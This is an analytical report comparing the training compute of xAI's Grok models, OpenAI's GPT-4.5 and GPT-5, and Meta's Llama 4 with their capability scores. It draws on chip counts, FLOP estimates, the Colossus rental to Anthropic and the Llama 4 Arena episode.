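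xAI reported a record 15.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where Claude Opus 4 had scored about 8.6%. It also reported 50.7% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test of academic knowledge. That second score belongs to Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model in parallel and so uses more inference compute. This time outsiders largely confirmed that the model was at the front. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported first places on ARC-AGI and on Artificial Analysis's index.

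Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* combined several competitions that Epoch AI or the independent testers at MathArena had run. Grok 4 scored 88%, against 85% for the previous best, which Epoch AI called a small step forward. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis found Grok 4 weaker than the similarly priced Claude Sonnet 4, especially at programming, and few companies adopted it.

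Grok 4 scores 146.9 on the ECI, just behind o3-pro at 147.5. Four weeks after Grok 4, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150 and seems to have come from a smaller training run than Grok 4's. The table tracks the gap between xAI and a leading rival.

| Date | xAI's model | Rival model | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Grok-2 (130.8) | o1 (142.7) | 11.9 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (139.1) | o1 (142.7) | 3.6 |
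| July 9, 2025 | Grok 4 (146.9) | o3-pro (147.5) | 0.6 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 (146.9) | GPT-5 (150) | 3.1 |
| End of 2025 | Grok 4 (146.9) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 8.2 |
| August 12, 2026 | Grok 4.6 (156.2) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 6.3 |

### What the compute bought

xAI started in 2023, and two years later its best model was level with OpenAI's. It had less experience than OpenAI or Google, but it could buy chips and install them faster than expected. Grok 3 gained about 8 points over Grok 2 in six months, when the best conventional models had been improving by about 6 points a year. xAI probably could not have caught up so quickly without Colossus.

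Chips alone can't explain xAI's progress, since Meta's AI lab probably had slightly more of them and still fell far behind. xAI also had strong researchers, according to SemiAnalysis, and it could follow others' proven methods. OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning on reasoning was effective, and xAI then did much more of it.

The last three rows support a less favorable reading of xAI's results. With the largest known cluster, xAI nearly tied for first place on the ECI for four weeks, but by the end of the year it was further behind than when Grok 3 came out. If record-breaking training runs produced the best models, both Grok 3 and Grok 4 should have taken first place at launch and held it for a while. Grok 4's deficit at launch was far too small to show whether they do. GPT-5 is stronger evidence against the claim, provided its training run really was smaller.

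One of xAI's rivals may have carried out a training run larger than the largest known one, without anybody being able to estimate its size. xAI announces its chip counts, which lets outsiders estimate its training runs, while its rivals have disclosed little since early 2025.

The fleet claim still fits this evidence fairly well. Colossus was the biggest single cluster, but at the end of 2024 xAI's whole fleet was only about half the size of OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, so xAI would be expected to trail them. It did better than that in July 2025, but by December its models were about as far behind OpenAI's as its chip fleet was.

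### The 11% utilization report

A large fleet provides less training compute if its chips are idle most of the time. By May 2026, The Information had reported that xAI's model FLOP utilization (MFU) was around 11%, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. The figure covered about 500,000 chips over a few recent weeks. A researcher at a rival company called it "appallingly low" but added that most of xAI's competitors struggle to pass 40%.

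If these figures are accurate, a lab at 11% utilization gets about as much useful computation from 500,000 chips as a lab at 40% gets from 140,000. That would largely explain why xAI fell behind in late 2025. It would not change the rank comparison, since xAI already had the smallest fleet of the five.

But the comparison with 40% may be unfair, because reinforcement learning lowers MFU. By Denain and Wu's estimates, 11% would be ordinary for a lab doing mostly reinforcement learning, and xAI had committed to it more publicly than any other lab. The Information doesn't mention this explanation and instead blames "bursty" work, in which chips sit idle while researchers study their results. Nobody has published how xAI divided its chips during those weeks, so we can't tell how much of the low utilization was unavoidable overhead and how much was waste.

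Tom's Hardware goes further and says that 89% of Colossus 1's computing power was wasted. It blames the mixture of chips, because in a synchronized training run the fast ones must wait for the slow ones. But The Information's figure covered more than twice as many chips as Colossus 1 contained, and the mixture would reduce capacity by too little to explain such a large loss. If 200,000 chips of the H100's generation ran alongside 20,000 GB200s, each worth 2.5 H100e, and every chip ran at the speed of an H100, the cluster would still deliver 88% of its capacity. Network delays and breakdowns could waste far more.

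xAI apparently thought its software was part of the trouble. 新智元 reports Musk's statement that engineers, including some who had worked on Starlink and Starship, spent six to eight months rewriting the code for training, reinforcement learning and inference from scratch in C and C++.

### Renting Colossus to rivals

In May 2026, ten months after Grok 4's release, SpaceX rented Anthropic, a competitor, the cluster that had trained the model. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would get all of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts, within the month. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI would keep using Colossus 2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the full agreement at roughly 325,000 chips across the two sites, which means about 100,000 of them were in Colossus 2.

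SpaceX's prospectus describes the rental as a way to earn money from unused capacity, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). SpaceX probably did have capacity to spare, since an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) estimated Grok's revenue at under $1 billion a year, compared with more than $40 billion for Anthropic.

Bloomberg's sources gave another reason in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026). SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three linked campuses, but the connections to Colossus 1 were too slow. The other two sites are more than 10 miles away, and *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) adds that an aging network and the mix of chip generations made the problem worse. Training across sites requires the chips to exchange updates constantly, so a slow link can hold up all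 of them. Anthropic wanted the chips for serving customers, where each answer needs only a small group of chips close together.

Both accounts can be true. Capacity that xAI couldn't connect to the rest of its fleet was unused for training. The same chips were evidently worth more to Anthropic than to xAI, and a count of H100e doesn't show that difference.

The rental is also a clear example of good models attracting compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference covered by Axios that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Demand for Claude let Anthropic pay for chips that had belonged to a lab with a weaker model.

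In May, Musk described SpaceX's compute deal with Anthropic as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic's October filing showed payments of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up from $1.25 billion in the first agreement. Neither side can now give notice before January 2027. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by late November SpaceX was earning more than half its income from renting compute to the two companies. xAI's experiments now use chips that SpaceX could rent out, and Musk had warned engineers that wasting chips could get them fired.

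### Grok in late 2026

xAI's models kept improving during these changes. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with the coding company Cursor, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported. Its 156.2 on the ECI put it between five and six months behind Claude Fable 5 at the recent rate of progress. xAI's own launch table told much the same story. Of its ten benchmarks, competitors had the best score on seven, by the count of Onyx Digital Intelligence, in *The table was honest*.

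When asked on November 10 whether the forthcoming Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said it could not and called Opus a masterpiece. 新智元 reported that several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing on December 7.

Grok 5 is meant to catch up. In November 2025 Musk said it would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, by a significant margin, and the plan was to release it in the first quarter of 2026. It still isn't out. In April he said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't specify which would become Grok 5. In November he thought it might need another two or three months.

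xAI has the hardware for a very large run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described Colossus 2 in November as the world's largest AI data center, although rivals rent part of it. If Grok 5 sets another record for training compute, it will repeat the test that Grok 3 and Grok 4 came close to passing, this time against Anthropic and OpenAI models that scored about 174 in November.

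## OpenAI: GPT-4.5's very large pretraining run and the smaller run behind GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute, yet GPT-5 was far more capable. Because the same company released both within six months, differences in data and staff explain less of this result than they would in a comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5.

### The GPT-4.5 run

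According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, every new OpenAI model for almost two years after GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 broke this pattern, and OpenAI called it "the next step in scaling the unsupervised learning paradigm", meaning more pretraining. It was probably also an attempt at the model OpenAI meant to call GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

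Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's pretraining run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and lasted 90 to 165 days, most likely from May to September 2024. Epoch based the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, which gives about 185 million H100-hours. At $2 per H100-hour, that comes to about $370 million, most of what OpenAI spent on the final runs of released models in 2024.

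At 30% utilization with 16-bit arithmetic, 185 million H100-hours give about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. *Pre-training isn't dead* estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, after comparing three rough methods: reported parameter and token counts, reported chip counts, and an extrapolation from GPT-3. GPT-4.5 therefore used roughly eight times GPT-4's compute, close to the tenfold increase that most commentators assume. Given Epoch AI's ranges, the multiple could be anywhere from four to 17. The central estimate for GPT-4.5 is below the estimates for Grok 3, but OpenAI's run ended at about the time xAI's began, so it may well have been the largest run anyone had finished by then.

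### A cool reception

GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o and two and a half times GPT-4's launch price. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, the system card, OpenAI's document on a model's safety tests, at first contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model." OpenAI removed that sentence from the updated version.

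The launch video showed small gains over GPT-4o and lower scores than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much. The researcher Andrej Karpathy polled people on samples of writing from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and most preferred GPT-4o's, although writing was supposed to be one of GPT-4.5's strengths. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

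OpenAI may have been disappointed too. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes the company found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

Interconnects reports that GPT-4.5 made large gains on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and had the best result so far on OpenAI's test of questions about individuals. OpenAI also advertised that the model invented fewer facts. These improvements are what one would expect from more pretraining if pretraining mainly gives a model knowledge. GPT-4.5 ranked in the middle in programming and technical subjects, where reasoning models had taken the lead.

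### Were the gains modest?

GPT-4.5 looks better on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than its reception suggested, though not in every comparison. The scores below come from Epoch AI.

| Compared with | ECI | GPT-4.5 (137.6) is ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 129.4 | 8.3 |
| Trend for non-reasoning models on GPT-4.5's release date | 135.6 | 2.1 |
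| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | 135.8 | 1.8 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 141.5 | −3.9 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | −5.0 |

GPT-4.5 scored 8.3 points higher than GPT-4o, a gain equal to about 16 months of progress at the pace of the time. Much of that gain was catching up, because OpenAI's conventional models had fallen behind Google's and Anthropic's. GPT-4.5 led Google's best conventional model by less than the margin of error.

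The two-point lead over the trend is slightly too small because Epoch AI included GPT-4.5 when fitting the line. Refitting the line to the other nine models lowers the trend to 134.9 and raises the lead to 2.7 points, or five to six months of progress. Two of the nine, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also more than 2.5 points from the refitted line, in opposite directions. GPT-4.5 was therefore a good conventional model for its date, but not extraordinary.

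o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, and the two models' 90% intervals don't overlap, so o1's lead is probably real. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added between 1 and 30% to GPT-4o's training compute. o1 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 scored eight points higher with roughly four to 20 times GPT-4o's compute. Part of o1's gain came from extra thinking at inference, but that thinking cost customers much less than GPT-4.5 did.

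### What scaling laws predicted

GPT-4.5 fell short of o1, but its benchmark scores matched or exceeded those predicted by scaling laws, which only concern the gains from more pretraining. *Pre-training isn't dead* based the predictions on Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of 2024, so differences in method should matter little, and the relationship between their pretraining compute and their benchmark scores should mostly show the effect of scale. Extending that relationship to ten times GPT-4's compute gives the predicted scores for GPT-4.5.

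A problem with this comparison is that methods improved in the two years between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead* therefore repeated the calculation starting from GPT-4 and assuming that better methods were worth a fourfold increase in compute each year, or 16-fold over two years. Combined with ten times the physical compute, this gives an effective increase of 160-fold. The two calculations gave very similar predictions.

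The result still depends on a tenfold increase that OpenAI never confirmed, and it extends the Llama trend beyond the largest Llama model. A reader also commented under the article that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks people watch, so GPT-4.5 could have reached the predicted scores even if its pretraining had gone worse than expected. Settling this would require measuring the base models, before any post-training.

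Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record in November 2026. In thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, while GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is still close to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was therefore better at predicting text than the flagship models OpenAI released over the rest of 2025. By this measure, the very large run succeeded in producing OpenAI's best base model for about a year, but customers preferred weaker base models with better post-training.

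### Why GPT-5 needed less

GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, 12 points more than GPT-4.5. It also broke OpenAI's pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5's final training run, including post-training, used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though it gives no figure for either. OpenAI's loss record is consistent with this. If GPT-5's base model was no better than GPT-5.2's, it was hardly better than GPT-4's, despite more than two years of improvements in methods. In that case, its pretraining was probably much smaller than GPT-4.5's. The loss record doesn't show how much reinforcement learning came afterward.

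According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The reasoning techniques of September 2024 then made it possible to put much more compute into post-training, and tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining did. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million and tripling post-training costs another $4 million, so post-training is the better investment if the benefits are equal.

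Epoch AI estimates that a model with reasoning post-training performs as well as a conventional model with about ten times the pretraining. In its illustration, a developer that keeps spending $2 million on post-training can cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance, which reduces the total training cost from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then spend part of the saving on more post-training and outperform GPT-4.5 while still using less compute.

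The ECI scores allow a rough check. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 135.8, close enough to GPT-4.5's 137.6 to count as a tie. If o1-preview also started from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 used between three and 20 times as much training compute. A factor of ten is near the middle of that range. However, this check depends on GPT-4o's size, which is uncertain, and o1-preview also needed more compute for each answer.

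### Why OpenAI didn't do both

Epoch AI thinks lack of time was the main reason OpenAI didn't get more out of post-training by applying it to GPT-4.5, or by adding more of it to a smaller model until the total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive with a large model, and each new recipe requires experiments and new training tasks. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models had been better than its own at programming and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Lower inference costs may have been another reason to use a small model, but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then taught a smaller one to imitate it.

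A shortage of chips ruled out the traditional hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Transformer estimates that a GPT-5 of that scale would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. You estimated that this would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000. It would take about 325,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Using half its chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed chips for its users and experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years would require compute to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. One every three years would require nearly fivefold annual growth.

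Although GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, mostly for experiments. The whole GPT-5 project therefore probably used more compute than the GPT-4.5 project. This fits the claim that model rank follows a developer's total compute better than the claim that it follows the size of its training runs.

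### Limits of the substitution

Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies with the benchmark. The dollar amounts are only illustrative. The $200 million figure is probably too low for GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI says the model cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which it estimates cost roughly $500 million.

The saving also isn't available for every kind of task. When Epoch AI studied whether AI progress had sped up, it found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. *Pre-training isn't dead* argues that a company whose customers want many different things has to pay for training in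 many fields, and that training in one field can make a model worse in another. More pretraining tends to help in all those fields at once.

The saving can't grow indefinitely either. Tripling post-training added little compute because post-training started at about 1% of the total. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months, and tripling it again would then double total training compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning used nearly as much compute as pretraining in Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5, and that the boost might be a one-time gain worth less than a year of normal progress. Epoch AI likewise expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year from September 2025.

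GPT-4.5 may also have helped train GPT-5, which could weaken the comparison between them. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the large model's compute should then count toward the smaller one's. Interconnects thought OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models long before its release, and that the GPT-4o version that won Karpathy's polls was probably one of them. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-5 was trained this way, but if it was, some of its performance comes from GPT-4.5's larger run.

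### The largest runs and the best models in 2025

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern in which the developers of the best models were mostly not the ones using the most training compute. Epoch AI observes that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year, which compounds to more than fiftyfold.

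The table compares six models from 2025, with GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Training compute relative to GPT-4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February | 12 to 18 times | 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | Less than 3 times | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February | About 8 times | 137.6 |
| o3 | April | Less than 3 times | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | July | About 20 times | 146.9 |
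| GPT-5 | August | Very likely less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out within ten days of both Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, so its higher score can't be due to a later release. Nor can o3's tie with Grok 4, since OpenAI released o3 nearly three months earlier. Across the six models, the rank correlation between training compute and ECI is about -0.3. Six hand-picked models can't establish a negative relationship, and there is no reason to expect one, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with a strong positive relationship.

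This doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering. In two of the three largest runs, the developer used little or no reinforcement learning by later standards, or was still working on it at launch. Grok 4 used a lot of it and nearly ranked first. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result while other companies worked on their algorithms. He thinks money is easier to get than good algorithms, which would explain why a newcomer might choose the larger run.

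Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was also not much slower than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, despite a smaller increase in training compute. One measure of capability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI reports that this length grew by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-3. If GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, it probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4.

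In a November 2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger broke down the ECI's trend by developer and concluded that the acceleration of late 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace about a year later. OpenAI's lead for most of 2025 may therefore be due more to its early adoption of large-scale reasoning training than to how many chips it had.

### Pretraining in 2026

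In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing so fast and OpenAI was adding chips quickly. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, also expected a return to larger training runs once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. OpenAI's loss record strongly suggests that they were right about pretraining.

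The Taiwanese newspaper report *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (自由時報, 2026) gives the exact losses as 0.986 for GPT-3.5, 0.913 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. According to thezvi, the improvement began with GPT-5.3, from February 2026. Cotra and Denain also place the bend in the trend at GPT-5.3. They left the unreleased model out of their fit, so the bend doesn't depend on it, but OpenAI's record covers only 13 models.

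With the exponent found by Kaplan and colleagues, and no change in methods, the drop from 0.913 to 0.761 would take 38 times GPT-4's compute, or nearly 10^27 FLOP. You had not expected a pretraining run of that size before 2027. But methods did change, and if they improved fourfold a year, as *Pre-training isn't dead* assumed, they could account for the whole drop without any extra compute. The exponent for OpenAI's code may also differ from the one Kaplan and colleagues measured on web text.

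According to 自由時報, OpenAI's Pachocki attributed the progress of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch announcement, also mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that gives compute a larger role. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its stock of chips kept growing. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved the technical problems, it could apply its accumulated research and chips in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three or four months, which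 would leave time for another between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw presents this as the simplest explanation to rule out, not as established fact. It fits the timing of the bend well, and it would mean that the flat years before 2026 reflect OpenAI's difficulties with large runs rather than a limit on what pretraining can do.

Some of the flatness might come from OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. thezvi reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and later models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. Comparisons among models with the same tokenizer, including those on either side of the 2026 bend, would not be affected. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is also an artifact. thezvi doubts that, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample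 of code is small.

GPT-6 Astra's better pretraining didn't immediately put OpenAI ahead on every index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on that month's version of the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. However, it needed only a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks, but OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token. *Pre-training isn't dead* had predicted something like this in 2025, because a larger model that needs fewer steps becomes the cheaper way to get an answer once reasoning is long and expensive enough.

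On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) shows loss falling over time at both companies. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But OpenAI's values come from its own code and can't be compared directly with another company's, and neither curve is plotted against FLOP. It is therefore still unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, tied for first on the ECI, came from the larger training run.

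## Meta: Llama 4's reception and the unreleased Behemoth

In July 2024 Meta was nearly level with the leaders. Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its training run used 16,000 H100s and was one of the largest known at the time, according to Epoch AI. By the end of the year Meta's AI lab had the third-largest fleet of the five developers, at a rough median estimate of 248,000 H100e. The fleet included a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, six times as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. If the fleet claim is right, Meta's next models should have stayed near the front.

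### The April 2025 release

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. All three use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. In Maverick's expert layers, each token goes to one shared block of parameters and one of 128 others, so only 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for any given token. Scout also has 17 billion active parameters, but only 109 billion in total.

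*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's launch announcement, claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and matched DeepSeek's new V3 in reasoning and coding. The ECI supports only the claim about GPT-4o.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 137.1 | 134.0–138.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | 135.8 | 132.7–137.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | 128.5–135.0 |
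| Llama 4 Scout | 130.5 | 125.8–132.0 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0–131.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |

Meta's comparisons for Maverick also left out reasoning models, which by then held the top places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released less than a week earlier, scored 144.6. On its page *Llama 4 Maverick*, Epoch AI ranks the model 15th of the 101 it was tracking at the time of release.

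Meta claimed that Scout could handle 10 million tokens of text at once. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported results from Fiction.live, which tests whether models can follow a long story. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%.

Some early scores were too low for reasons unrelated to the models. Artificial Analysis had been marking multiple-choice answers wrong if they began "The best answer is". After it started accepting that wording, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven results on hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly. He also denied a rumor that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Epoch AI lists Maverick at 67% on GPQA Diamond, a set of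 difficult science questions, close to the 69.8% Meta reported. This suggests the published score was roughly right, but it doesn't disprove the rumor, because a model that had seen the questions would do equally well in both tests.

### The version on Arena

In the announcement, Meta also advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick in second place. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. After users noticed the difference, Arena's operator published more than 2,000 of the matchups behind the score. The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator promised to update its policies and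 add the released version to Arena.

Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena didn't specifically forbid customized models, and that the entry's name ended in "Experimental". But readers were not told that the score didn't apply to the public model. Meta responded that it experiments with many versions.

By April 12, the released Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, whereas the experimental version had ranked second. The gap in rank exaggerates the difference between them, because many scores were close together and some old models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Style explains only part of the difference, since the experimental version still ranked fifth when Arena adjusted for length and formatting.

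In the first week of April, Meta ranked third in compute and second on Arena, which looked like good support for the fleet claim. That support was gone a week later, even though Meta's chips and public model had not changed.

### How much compute Llama 4 used

Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists about 22 trillion training tokens for Maverick and 40 trillion for Scout. The 6ND rule gives pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the active parameters, which are the ones used to process each token.

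Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Scout: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1-405B has no separate experts, so all 405 billion parameters count. Meta put the Llama 4 data at more than 30 trillion tokens and more than double that of Llama 3, which suggests about 15 trillion for the older model:

Llama 3.1-405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

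A comparison in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* implies a slightly higher figure of 3.8 × 10^25. By either estimate, Maverick used about a sixteenth as much compute as the model it replaced.

The hardware figures are consistent with the FLOP estimate for Maverick. The model card reports 2.38 million H100-hours of pretraining for Maverick and 5 million for Scout. Maverick's estimate implies 26% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary. Even if its chips had run at the higher speed Meta reported for Behemoth, they would have performed only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1-405B's total.

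Meta's 100,000-chip cluster could have supplied the H100-hours used to train Maverick in one day, and those used to train both models in about three days. Grok 3, released two months before Llama 4, used 130 to 200 times as much training compute as Maverick and scored six points higher.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.6–3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
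| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.0 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | More than 30 trillion | About 5.2 × 10^25 | Never released |

Maverick scored highest on the ECI of the three released models despite having the least training compute, and the model with the most compute scored lowest, though the differences are small. Maverick also did better in Meta's own tests. Before post-training, it was about level with Llama 3.1-405B on the MMLU exam (85.5% against 85.2%) and ahead in mathematics (61.2% against 53.5%). After post-training, it led by 21 points on GPQA Diamond. Scout had nearly twice Maverick's training compute but scored only 79.6% on MMLU before post-training. The most likely reason is that Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters, so it can store more knowledge.

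Maverick was also trained partly to imitate Behemoth during pretraining, a technique called distillation, and its own FLOP count leaves out the compute used to train Behemoth. Adding all of Behemoth's pretraining compute would bring Maverick's total to about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 40 to 50% more than Llama 3.1-405B. This is the most one could reasonably count, and it is less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for Grok 3.

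Meta evidently prioritized low running costs. It trained Maverick on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, compared with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended to get the lowest loss from a training budget. Scout fits on one H100 when compressed, and Maverick fits on a single server. The Decoder gives Maverick's median price as $0.24 per million input tokens, up to ten times less than GPT-4o's.

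The Llama 4 models came from small training runs and ranked low, which is consistent with the training-run claim. Their low rank does count against the fleet claim, because Meta had enough chips for a run many times larger.

### Behemoth

Behemoth was supposed to be the large model, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta announced it while it was still in training and claimed that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

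Even Behemoth's pretraining run was modest for its time. If the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the central estimate for GPT-4.5. Under the scaling exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, using 40% more compute than Llama 3.1-405B lowers the loss by less than 2%, so nearly all of any improvement over the older model had to come from better methods and data.

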